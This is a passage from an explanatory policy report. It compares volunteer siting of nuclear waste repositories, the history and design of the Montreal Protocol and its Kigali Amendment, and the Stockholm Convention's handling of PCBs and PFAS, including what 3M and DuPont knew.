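Canada provides the clearest case of a community without a reactor agreeing to take spent fuel. Its Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the power companies fund, invited communities to volunteer in 2010, and 22 came forward. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario, after two communities had agreed to go ahead. One was Ignace, a small town whose council had signed an agreement worth C$170 million over about 80 years, and where 77 per cent of participants in a local poll were in favour. The other was Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, an Indigenous community whose members voted to let detailed studies proceed, without giving final approval to the repository.

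The main difficulty has been deciding whose consent counts. Two communities had a veto, and some of their neighbours believe they should have one too. Eagle Lake First Nation says the site lies in its traditional territory and went to court because the organisation did not treat it as a host. Other First Nations object to fuel being transported across their land and to the risk to rivers downstream, and Indigenous opposition continued in 2026.

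The United Kingdom also asked for volunteers, with much less success. Two district councils in west Cumbria, home of the Sellafield nuclear complex, wanted to go ahead in 2013, but Cumbria County Council, which also had a veto, blocked the plan. The government started again in 2018 and gave the county tier less power to block a site. It offered each participating area up to £1 million a year for local projects, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling began.

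Five areas joined the new process, and three have left. South Holderness in Yorkshire, where the council withdrew within weeks, and the Lincolnshire coast left because of local opposition. Allerdale in Cumbria dropped out in 2023 because it had too little suitable rock. nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026), which reposts a report from the trade publication Energy Voice, wrongly attributes Allerdale's departure to local opposition as well.

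By November 2026 only west Cumbria remained, according to *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026). The two areas there, Mid Copeland and South Copeland, are close to Sellafield, which already stores about 80 per cent of the country's most hazardous waste. Local support is not secure even there. Environmental groups left the South Copeland partnership in July, according to *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026).

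The national government is currently delaying the process. In May, Nuclear Waste Services, the public body in charge, recommended which area or areas should go on to deep drilling, but ministers had still not decided by late November. David Moore, a councillor whose ward includes Sellafield, told Cooper that ministers had promised an answer before the summer and that he feared the community would "walk away from the process". A government watchdog rates the project "red", meaning that it has significant problems. The repository could cost between £20 billion and £53 billion in 2017–18 prices and would open in the 2050s at the earliest.

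### Consent compared with other explanations

| Country | Could the host refuse? | Was there already a nuclear site there? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Yes | Yes | Licensed, not yet in use |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Under construction |
| Canada | Yes | No | Site chosen, approvals still needed |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, in the area still taking part | No site |
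| Switzerland | No, since 2005 | No, but reactors nearby | Site proposed, licence under review |
| United States | Only until Congress overrode the veto | Weapons testing ground next door | Yucca Mountain halted |

The best evidence for seeking local consent comes from comparing each Nordic company's earlier and later attempts, because the company, the waste and the source of money stayed the same. TVO and SKB both failed when they drilled before asking, and both made progress once they asked first. The change also had a political effect that Darst and Dawson consider essential. When an unwilling town can withdraw from the process, its protest movement tends to dissolve, whereas a government that imposes a site unites the neighbours with national campaigners against nuclear power, as happened at Gorleben in Germany and Yucca Mountain. Italy imposed a site in November 2003, naming the southern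 town of Scanzano Jonico by emergency decree, but removed the name from the decree after two weeks of protest.

But giving communities the right to refuse does not make them willing to host a repository. In Finland and Sweden, most of the communities without nuclear plants that reached a vote or an opinion poll said no. In Kuhmo and Äänekoski, just over half of residents still opposed the repository in 1999, after years of campaigning by the companies. Darst and Dawson call the places that agreed "nuclear oases", where the industry already provided jobs and people were used to it. The British search has narrowed to the same kind of place.

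Switzerland shows that a country can also pick a site without a local veto. It abolished the cantonal veto after Nidwalden's second refusal, and in 2022 its waste company proposed a site north of Zurich. Residents still take part in regional conferences, and opponents can force a national referendum on the licence, so the site is not yet final.

Jobs and familiarity do not explain everything either. Eurajoki had lived with reactors since the 1970s but refused the waste until the export ban changed its prospects, and Ignace agreed without having any reactors. Both places expected lasting economic benefits. Eurajoki wanted tax revenue and another reactor, while Ignace had lost much of its employment in mining and on the railway. The next reactor may have been the most valuable benefit on offer in Finland, and a country that is not building reactors cannot offer one.

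Vehmas and colleagues emphasise trust as the explanation. Finns generally trust the state, its experts and its engineers, and the chapter describes a political culture that prizes consensus. This probably helps to explain why successive governments, nearly all of them coalitions, left the 1983 timetable alone. Trust cannot explain why Lavia and Ikaalinen refused, since both are also in Finland. National polls have also regularly found that more Finns doubt the safety of geological disposal than believe in it. Trust in institutions may matter mainly because it leads doubters to let the process continue.

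Geology limits how far a country can rely on volunteers. The Nordic countries have large areas of old, hard rock, and KBS-3 depends heavily on its canisters and clay, so the companies could look for a willing town first and check the rock afterwards. Britain's rock is more varied, and an area can take part in good faith and still be unsuitable, as happened in Allerdale. Because the Nordic design relies less on finding exceptional rock, its safety depends more on the canister, which is why the argument about copper was so serious.

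The programmes also differ in who pays and who is in charge. Finland and Sweden made the waste producers responsible and kept the money in separate funds. In Britain a public body runs the programme and depends on government spending decisions. According to Cooper, the nuclear regulator has blamed those decisions for slowing progress. The British government therefore copied the Nordic practice of inviting volunteers but not the arrangements that kept the Nordic programmes going between votes. Canada, whose producers also pay, has got further than Britain, although it too began its current search for volunteers only around 2010.

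The two clear successes had nearly all of these advantages, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Dekker and van Est conclude from their study of ten countries that no universal blueprint exists. Canada may provide a better test over the next decade, because it has consent and secure funding but chose a place without a nuclear industry, and neighbouring communities dispute the choice.

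## Why limits on ozone-depleting chemicals were agreed and kept tightening

Unlike burying nuclear waste, protecting the ozone layer requires countries to act together, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere. A refrigerator leaking in Osaka affects Chile almost as much as one leaking in Santiago. Each government would gain if all the others stopped making the gases while its own factories continued. Jehn, in a blog post on the history of the ozone treaty, notes that many economists doubted whether governments could solve such a problem internationally. Governments took thirteen years from the first warning to agree on limits, then tightened them much more quickly.

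### The spray-can ban

When Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis about CFCs in 1974, nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Molina, quoted by IISD, recalled that they took the finding to politicians and journalists as well as other scientists because they saw no other way to get society to act.

DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, called the theory unproven but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health. American shoppers began buying fewer CFC spray cans without waiting for that evidence or for regulation, and the household-products company S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975. A National Academy of Sciences review supported the theory in 1976, and the federal government banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

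Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, but the ban cost little because propane, butane or a hand pump did the same job, often for less money. Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted CFC sprays. Voters in these countries had little reason to punish their governments, since a can of deodorant cost much the same as before.

### The stall of the early 1980s

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit the remaining uses of CFCs, most of which had no cheap substitute. Producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse. DuPont had identified possible replacements in the 1970s but expected them to cost several times as much as CFCs. It wound down the research around 1980 because nobody would buy the alternatives without a rule against CFCs.

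The research also gave governments a respectable reason to wait, because the hazard appeared to be shrinking. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that steady CFC production would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. But these estimates assumed that production would stay level, and by 1983 it was growing again. Waiting also didn't make limits on CFCs cheaper, because the companies best placed to develop substitutes had largely stopped trying.

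Diplomats were stuck for a different reason. Each side wanted controls that would, in effect, make the other pay. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had adopted a plan for ozone research in 1977, and in 1981 governments decided to draft a treaty. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, and most of them already had a national one. The European Community, whose producers sold a lot of CFCs for spray cans, preferred a cap on production capacity like the one it already had. European factories were running well below capacity, so the cap would have let their output grow for years.

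The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore contained no limits. Its members committed to research, monitoring and sharing data, and negotiators agreed to try again for binding controls by 1987. Jehn argues that this was useful groundwork because governments could settle the administrative questions before they had to agree on cuts.

### Whether the ozone hole produced the 1987 agreement

Two months after the Vienna meeting, the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted anything like it. Jehn and IISD both describe the discovery as the shock that got the negotiations moving, as do most popular accounts.

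The dates make that account doubtful. In 1986 and most of 1987, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, solar activity or a change in air circulation had caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. Research aircraft flew into it in August and September 1987, and NASA announced the strongest evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

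By then, a large international assessment published in 1986 had replaced a series of competing national reviews and concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause serious ozone loss. American industry had also accepted the idea of an international limit. In spring 1987, according to Benedick, the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits of controls would far exceed the costs. The finding helped defeat opponents of controls within the administration, including an interior secretary who had reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead.

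The United States asked for cuts of about 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. Twenty-four countries and the Community signed a treaty on 16 September 1987 that would halve the production and consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. It would also freeze the production and consumption of halons, the bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers.

The ozone hole probably helped bring about the 1987 agreement by keeping the ozone layer in the news, but its influence on the later tightening is much clearer. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel confirmed that chlorine was mainly responsible for the hole and found that ozone had also thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. A fifty per cent cut no longer looked adequate, because it would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising.

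### Why DuPont changed its position

In February 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its old promise to stop making CFCs if they proved dangerous. The company's chairman refused on 4 March, saying that scientists did not agree that stopping was necessary. The NASA-led panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs altogether. It closed its last CFC plant in 1999, according to IISD.

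DuPont could afford to do this because CFCs brought in only about $600 million a year, or 2 per cent of its revenue. Jehn contrasts DuPont with oil companies, which would have little left if they gave up fossil fuels. It also helped that five companies made nearly all American CFCs, so they could work out a common position quickly and governments knew whom to regulate.

Substitutes were closer to being available than the companies had acknowledged. In 1986 DuPont told the EPA that it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It had known of some of the candidates for a decade but had lacked customers for them.

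American producers also feared that they would face strict rules at home while their foreign competitors did not. The 1978 ban had already cost them sales that European companies kept. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate chemicals that could reasonably be expected to harm the stratosphere. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the agency in 1984 for failing to do so, and won a deadline for a decision. More American regulation was therefore likely with or without a treaty, but a treaty would also bind British, French and German producers. In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont soon went somewhat further.

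The prospect of selling substitutes made it tolerable for DuPont to lose the fight against regulation, and gave it good reason to want a fast and uniform phase-out once it had decided to leave the CFC market. Jehn makes the stronger claim that DuPont pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The record does not fully support this, because a company that saw a ban mainly as a business opportunity would hardly have shelved its research in 1980 or refused the senators in 1988.

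### What the treaty was worth to the United States

The EPA estimated in 1988 what the Montreal Protocol would cost and save the United States. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, reports the figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), and the economist Scott Barrett, who is not the Lake Barrett of the American waste programme, uses them in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). They are in billions of 1985 dollars:

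| | With the treaty | United States acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. The totals depend heavily on the discount rate and the value placed on a life. IISD gives a lower estimate of 2.3 million American deaths avoided by 2100. Even if the EPA's estimate of the benefits were ten times too high, the benefits would still be about 17 times the costs.

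On these figures, the United States would gain from making the cuts even if no other country did. As the largest consumer of CFCs, it had no reason to wait for another country to go first, which removed the usual cause of a war of attrition. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage. The EPA expected other countries' production to keep growing, so that about half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 with or without American cuts. With the treaty, it expected a loss of about 1 per cent. Other countries' participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States and added nothing to the cost of its own cuts, so it had a strong interest in designing a treaty that they would join.

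### The trade ban and how it attracted members

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with non-members, or import products from them that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed outside would therefore lose export markets and find it increasingly hard to buy the chemicals. Non-members that can show they comply with the limits are exempt. The ban does not cover goods that are made with CFCs but do not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, although Jehn says that it did. The treaty told members to consider including these goods, but in 1993 they decided that this was impractical.

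To see how such a ban can work, suppose that joining the treaty costs a small country 4 units, the price of replacing its CFCs. Staying out costs it 1 unit for every tenth of the world market already in the treaty. We can ignore the benefit to the ozone layer, because a small country gets nearly all of it whether or not it joins.

| Share of the market inside | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
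|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | Stay out |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | Stay out |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | Join |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | Join |

Joining is worthwhile only once the treaty covers more than 40 per cent of the market. Below that share, the treaty collapses because members gain by leaving; at 20 per cent, each would save 2. Above 40 per cent, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest, until everyone has joined. The example therefore has two stable outcomes, no membership and full membership, and the difficulty is getting from the first to the second.

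The Montreal negotiators dealt with this by letting the treaty take effect only once at least eleven countries, with at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. In the example, staying out would cost 6.7 once that threshold was met. A government could ratify early without any risk of paying 4 while most of the market stayed outside. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989.

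Scott Barrett considers the trade ban the most important part of the design, and notes that the threat alone made it work. Because members hardly ever had to use the ban against a sizeable country, its effect is hard to measure. South Korea, which exported electronics and appliances, joined in 1992, much as the theory predicts. But producers were already abandoning CFCs by then, so South Korean manufacturers would have needed substitutes anyway.

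### The fund and the grace period

The trade ban was less of a threat to India and China, which had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. If exclusion costs such a country only 0.3 for each tenth of the market inside the agreement, it would lose 2.7 by staying out when 90 per cent is inside. Joining would cost it 4, so it would need a payment of more than 1.3 to join.

The original treaty let developing countries postpone each cut by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. A delay like this lowers the cost of joining. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a cost of 4 due in ten years is worth about 2.5 today, which would lower the tipping point in the example from 40 to 25 per cent.

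That was not enough for India and China, which refused to join without financial help. In London in 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes, such as the cost of new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

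The payments continue. In November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. New contributions will be $120 million a year, less than the US government pays power companies in most years for failing to collect their nuclear waste.

### Expert panels and the adjustment procedure

Three expert panels report to the members. One reviews the science of the ozone layer, and another reviews the effects of ultraviolet radiation. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studies how to replace each chemical in each use, through committees on subjects such as refrigeration, foams and fire extinguishers. Many people on these committees are engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. This creates a conflict of interest, but it also gives the panel information that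 no environment ministry has. Engineers who say a substitute is impossible may also have to defend that claim to a competitor who is about to sell one.

In 1989 the first technology review found that the world could give up at least 95 per cent of the CFCs covered by the treaty by 2000. Members used the adjustment procedure to turn findings like this into law. It works as follows:

1. The panels report that faster cuts are needed or feasible.
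2. Members agree on new dates, by consensus if they can. If not, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
3. The new dates bind every member about six months after formal notification, and no parliament has to ratify them.

Adding a new chemical is slower. It requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members have amended the treaty five times and adjusted it six times. The final date for CFCs in developed countries moved like this:

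| Meeting | Limit on CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half by the late 1990s |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

The London meeting also added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents, by amendment.

Under this procedure, inaction leaves the stricter limit in force, which is the reverse of its usual effect. A government that dislikes an adjustment has to overturn it at the next meeting or leave the whole treaty, which takes a year's notice and exposes the country to the trade ban. By contrast, a new American administration could stop work at Yucca Mountain by leaving it out of the budget.

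The arrangement works less well when the users of a chemical are well organised. Methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, came under the treaty in 1992. Jehn describes how American growers lobbied to keep it. Earlier exemptions had covered uses that society needed and could not replace, but a grower could get one for methyl bromide by arguing that a ban would cause "significant market disruption". This delayed the phase-out by several years, although research had already suggested that no such disruption would occur, and none did. Unlike DuPont, the growers would have to buy the substitutes and could not profit from selling them.

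### Four explanations

Benedick gives most of the credit to diplomacy. He emphasises American leadership, sustained pressure from environmental groups, and the work of Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP and brought the main delegations together for informal talks. Diplomacy certainly affected the terms, but it explains the timing less convincingly, since many of the same governments had met in Vienna in March 1985 and failed to agree on any limits.

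Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to assessment. He argues that the 1986 science assessment ended a decade in which each side could quote its own experts, and that the technology panel then kept finding that companies could do more than they had thought. His account fits the sequence of events well, particularly after 1987. But an authoritative assessment speeds up action only if it finds a serious hazard, and the National Academy's reports of 1982 and 1984, though careful, slowed action down.

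Scott Barrett argues that the treaty made joining in each country's interest. For rich countries, the benefits of cuts exceeded the costs, while trade restrictions and the fund gave other countries reason to join. This explains the near-universal membership better than the other theories. It does not explain well why governments did nothing in the early 1980s, when ozone was as valuable as it was in 1987.

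Charles Sabel and David Victor argue in *Fixing the Climate* (2022) that nobody knew in 1987 how to eliminate CFCs. Governments set provisional targets, worked with companies to eliminate the chemicals one use at a time, and revised the targets as they learned more. Companies cooperated because the alternative was a ban that ignored their difficulties.

Barrett disagrees with Sabel and Victor largely over whether substitutes were already cheap or became cheap because of the treaty. For spray cans they were cheap from the start, and countries banned CFCs in them without any treaty. For refrigerants and solvents, regulation or the prospect of it mostly came first. DuPont set aside its candidate substitutes until regulation was likely, and electronics companies discovered only in the late 1980s that they could clean circuit boards with water-based products, or redesign the process so that the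 boards didn't need cleaning. That favours Sabel and Victor's explanation of why the limits kept tightening. Their theory does little to explain the first agreement, for which the calculations of 1987 and the producers' fear of uneven rules seem more important.

### The CFC-11 emissions of 2012 to 2019

The Montreal Protocol required every member to stop making CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not explain the increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

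Scientists compared measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind patterns and traced about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed some illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

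This serious breach lasted for about six years before anyone reported it. It did not show up in members' own production reports. Scientists detected it because a few monitoring stations happened to be downwind, and NOAA's 2022 assessment could still trace only "at least half" of the unexpected emissions to a region.

The treaty's members have not closed that gap. At their November 2026 meeting they discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but adopted no decision because they could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. There is now a similar discrepancy between measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and what countries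 report. Members responded by encouraging each other to share data voluntarily.

### Substitutes that became the next problem

Many companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. HFCs, which contain no chlorine, then replaced HCFCs. Both are greenhouse gases. The treaty's own figures for three common refrigerants show the trade-off:

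| Refrigerant | Harm to ozone (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming effect per tonne (CO₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |

Each step improved on the one before, but by 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year as people around the world bought air conditioners. That October, after seven years of negotiation, members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under the ozone treaty although they do not deplete ozone.

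The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the timetable for cutting HFCs. Developed countries began their cuts in 2019, most developing countries had to start in 2024, and a smaller group that includes India starts in 2028. The final cuts, due between 2036 and 2047, are 80 to 85 per cent, so the amendment still allows some HFC use. Of the treaty's 198 members, 175 have ratified the amendment, and almost all of those have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, though one year of decline is a short record. Without the amendment, the Secretariat would have expected emissions to almost triple between 2020 and 2050.

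The Secretariat expects the cuts to prevent 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100, close to NOAA's range of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Its executive secretary gave delegates a higher figure in November, up to one degree, but that included the effect of more efficient cooling equipment.

The amendment reuses much of the 1987 design, including staggered dates, payments from the fund and a ban on trade with non-members that takes effect in 2033. Chemical companies again had newer products to sell. Some of these break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a fluorine compound that persists in water, so they may have to be replaced too.

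The treaty also does little about gas that companies have already sold. It limits production and consumption, but an old refrigerator can leak for years. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a primer from an advocacy institute, estimates that fluorinated gases equivalent to 61 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide will be sold in products by 2050. That is about three quarters of the 80 billion tonnes that the Secretariat expects the Kigali timetable to save by then. Maintaining equipment better and recovering gas from it when it is scrapped could prevent much of the leakage.

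### How far the ozone layer has recovered

NOAA's 2022 assessment is the latest published in full. The next one had its final authors' meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and NOAA has since published the executive summary. The new assessment will also cover proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, which could affect ozone.

Recent measurements are consistent with a slow recovery. At its worst, the 2025 Antarctic hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to the WMO. The 2026 hole was much bigger, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, told NOAA that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. Newman also sees the hole's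 tendency to form later in the year as a sign of healing.

The remaining threats are mostly things the treaty does not limit. Reimann and colleagues estimated how much industrial feedstocks could delay the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth reports that debris from spacecraft could add to that delay and push full recovery towards the 2070s. Members could control feedstocks much as they did CFCs, since a limited number of chemical plants use them. Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, and Jehn points out that the protocol doesn't regulate it. It would be harder to control because most human emissions come from fertilised soil and manure on hundreds of millions of farms, and no company has a substitute for nitrogen fertiliser that it wants governments to require.

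## Why persistent pollutants are still regulated late

Governments agreed on the Stockholm Convention, a global treaty against persistent pollutants, in 2001, fourteen years after the Montreal Protocol and nearly forty after *Silent Spring*. It has worked reasonably well against the chemicals it first covered. Levels of DDT and several other old pesticides have fallen in Arctic air and in human milk, though national bans from the 1970s onwards explain part of the decline. The treaty has done much less about newer chemicals, which governments usually add to its lists after decades of use.

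### How a chemical gets onto the list

The treaty took effect in May 2004 and had 186 members twenty years later, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), from a news service that covers environmental talks. Members put chemicals on three lists, depending on whether they want to eliminate them, restrict them or reduce their unintentional release. Dioxins, which form when waste burns, are on the third list. Adding a chemical takes five steps:

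1. A member country nominates it.
2. A committee of 31 experts checks it against screening criteria.
3. The committee writes a risk profile, which assesses whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to justify global action. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop.
4. The committee examines costs and substitutes, then recommends a listing and any exemptions.
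5. The members decide at their conference, normally held every two years. If they can't reach consensus, a three-quarters majority is enough.

The screening criteria are:

| Property | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life of more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment |
| Accumulation | Concentration in fish or other aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 |
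| Long-range transport | Measurements far from the source, or a half-life in air of more than two days |
| Harm | Evidence of damage to health or the environment (no number) |

The Stockholm Convention screens chemicals for build-up in animals using two thresholds. The first is a concentration in aquatic animals 5,000 times that in the water. The second, used when such data are missing, is a log Kow of 5. Log Kow measures how a chemical divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, and a value of 5 means that the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times higher. Both thresholds suit the fat-soluble chemicals that worried governments in the 1990s, but PFAS, the large family of fluorine compounds, mostly bind to proteins instead. One of them, PFOS, did not reach the 5,000 threshold in fish. The convention's review committee still accepted it because predators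 such as polar bears carried high levels, which the convention allows as alternative evidence. A chemical that persists and travels far but does not build up in animals can still fail the screening, even if it is in the drinking water of millions of people.

The Stockholm Convention first covered 12 chemicals and now covers 37. The latest three, added in May 2025, are the insecticide chlorpyrifos, a group of chlorinated paraffins used in plastics, and a group of PFAS that repel water and grease (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025). Governments had nominated all three in 2021, so the procedure took four years. But chlorpyrifos had been on sale since 1965. Most of the delay came before anyone nominated it, so a faster committee would have made little difference.

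The chlorpyrifos listing came with 22 exemptions, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. Exemptions normally expire after five years, but members can extend them. The environmental lawyer Giulia Carlini complains in Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* that governments also added exemptions that the expert committee had never discussed. Some exemptions are probably needed to reach agreement, since a country that relies on chlorpyrifos against locusts could otherwise refuse the listing.

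Members have a year to reject a new listing, which makes listings less binding than adjustments to the ozone treaty. Some members, including China and India, declared when they joined that no new listing would apply to them until they ratified it. The number of chemicals on the list therefore overstates what many members have agreed to control.

The United States signed the treaty in 2001 but has never ratified it, so it attends meetings as an observer without a vote. Before ratification, Congress would have to give the EPA power to carry out the treaty. Bills to do so stalled in the 2000s over how far a new international listing should lead to domestic action. Concern about new listings was a weaker objection than it looked, because the United States could have made the same declaration as China and India. It has banned most of the original 12 chemicals under its own laws, but it was the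 largest producer and consumer of PCBs and now has one of the worst records on disposing of them, according to EHN's *PCB pollution*.

### PCBs and the deadlines of 2025 and 2028

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily liquids that withstand heat and do not conduct electricity. Manufacturers made about 1.3 million tonnes of them between 1929 and 1990, mostly for electrical transformers and capacitors but also for paints and sealants. The Swedish chemist Sören Jensen found them in wildlife in 1966, and many countries, including the United States, banned them in the late 1970s.

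The Stockholm Convention banned new production of PCBs but gave members until 2025 to take equipment containing them out of use, and until 2028 to deal safely with the waste. Governments agreed to these deadlines 24 and 27 years in advance. They had a sensible reason to allow so much time, since a transformer can last forty years and replacing it at the end of its life costs little extra.

Most countries did not meet the 2025 deadline. *Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) estimated that at most 30 per cent of countries were on track to meet the 2028 deadline, and that more than 10 million tonnes of material containing PCBs remained, mostly in countries that lacked the means to manage it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that both deadlines seemed out of reach. The UN Development Programme's *Eliminating Polychlorinated Biphenyls* (2025) adds that many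 contaminated transformers are still in use. According to UNITAR, a UN training institute, a full count of what members achieved by 2025 will come in a global report due in 2027.

Finding the PCBs is a large part of the problem. Equipment counts as contaminated at 50 parts per million, so one kilogram of PCBs can contaminate 20 tonnes of oil. Repair workshops spread PCBs by topping up clean transformers with used oil, and inspectors often have to test each transformer to know whether it is contaminated. UNDP says many countries found large gaps and inconsistencies when they tried to compile an inventory.

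The wording of the deadlines also made them easy to miss. Members have to make "determined efforts" to meet the two dates (Harte, 2025, *PCBs elimination goals under the scope of the Stockholm Convention*, written for the treaty's secretariat), so a country that tried and failed has arguably complied. The treaty had no procedure until 2023 for dealing with members that broke its rules, and it set no intermediate targets for the share of equipment to remove.

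Finland's 1983 timetable for nuclear waste was even longer, but it had intermediate dates and applied to companies that had to set money aside. EHN reports that Canada and Czechia are close to meeting the 2028 goal for PCBs. Canada's own regulations had set an earlier date for its most contaminated equipment. Both countries are richer than most that are behind, so wealth may explain their progress as much as intermediate dates do.

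### What 3M and DuPont knew

There are about 10,000 PFAS, and industry makes and uses more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). They repel water, grease and dirt and withstand high heat, so manufacturers put them in raincoats, frying pans, firefighting foam and medical devices. The American company 3M began making one of them, PFOA, in the late 1940s. DuPont bought PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia.

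Both companies had evidence of harm long before regulators did. Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff (2023) analysed internal documents, many from lawsuits against DuPont, in *The Devil They Knew*. Together with other court records, the documents give this sequence:

- **1961.** A DuPont toxicologist reports that Teflon-related materials enlarge the livers of laboratory animals and advises handling them with extreme care.
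- **1970.** DuPont's laboratory finds that PFOA is highly toxic when inhaled.
- **1975.** Two outside scientists, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, tell 3M they have found a fluorine compound in blood from ordinary blood banks. The company professes ignorance, then identifies the compound in its own laboratory as PFOS.
- **1978.** Monkeys die in 3M's tests of PFOS.
- **1981.** DuPont learns of birth defects in two babies of employees who had worked with PFOA.
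- **1984.** DuPont finds PFOA in tap water near its plant.

3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was in the blood of the general population, and in 2000 it announced that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA. The agency got DuPont's evidence in 2001 from documents that the company had been forced to hand over. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle had died beside one of its landfills, sent them to the EPA. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, without admitting liability, to settle charges that it had withheld information on risks.

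While the companies kept their evidence to themselves, the government was mostly not deferring a decision, because it lacked that evidence. The first national limits on PFAS in American drinking water came in 2024, 63 years after the toxicologist's warning, and the EPA had DuPont's evidence for only the last 23 of those years. Some evidence was public by 1976, when Taves and Guy published their findings and suggested that the compound came from commercial products, but regulators did not follow it up.

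### Who has to prove what

The EPA would have struggled to act even with better information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed about 62,000 chemicals already in use to stay on the market. To order tests on one of them, the agency needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, which was often hard to get without tests. To restrict one, the agency had to show that the risk was unreasonable and that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. A court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban on these grounds in 1991, and the agency did not ban another existing chemical under the same part of the law for more than 25 years. Congress relaxed the requirements in 2016.

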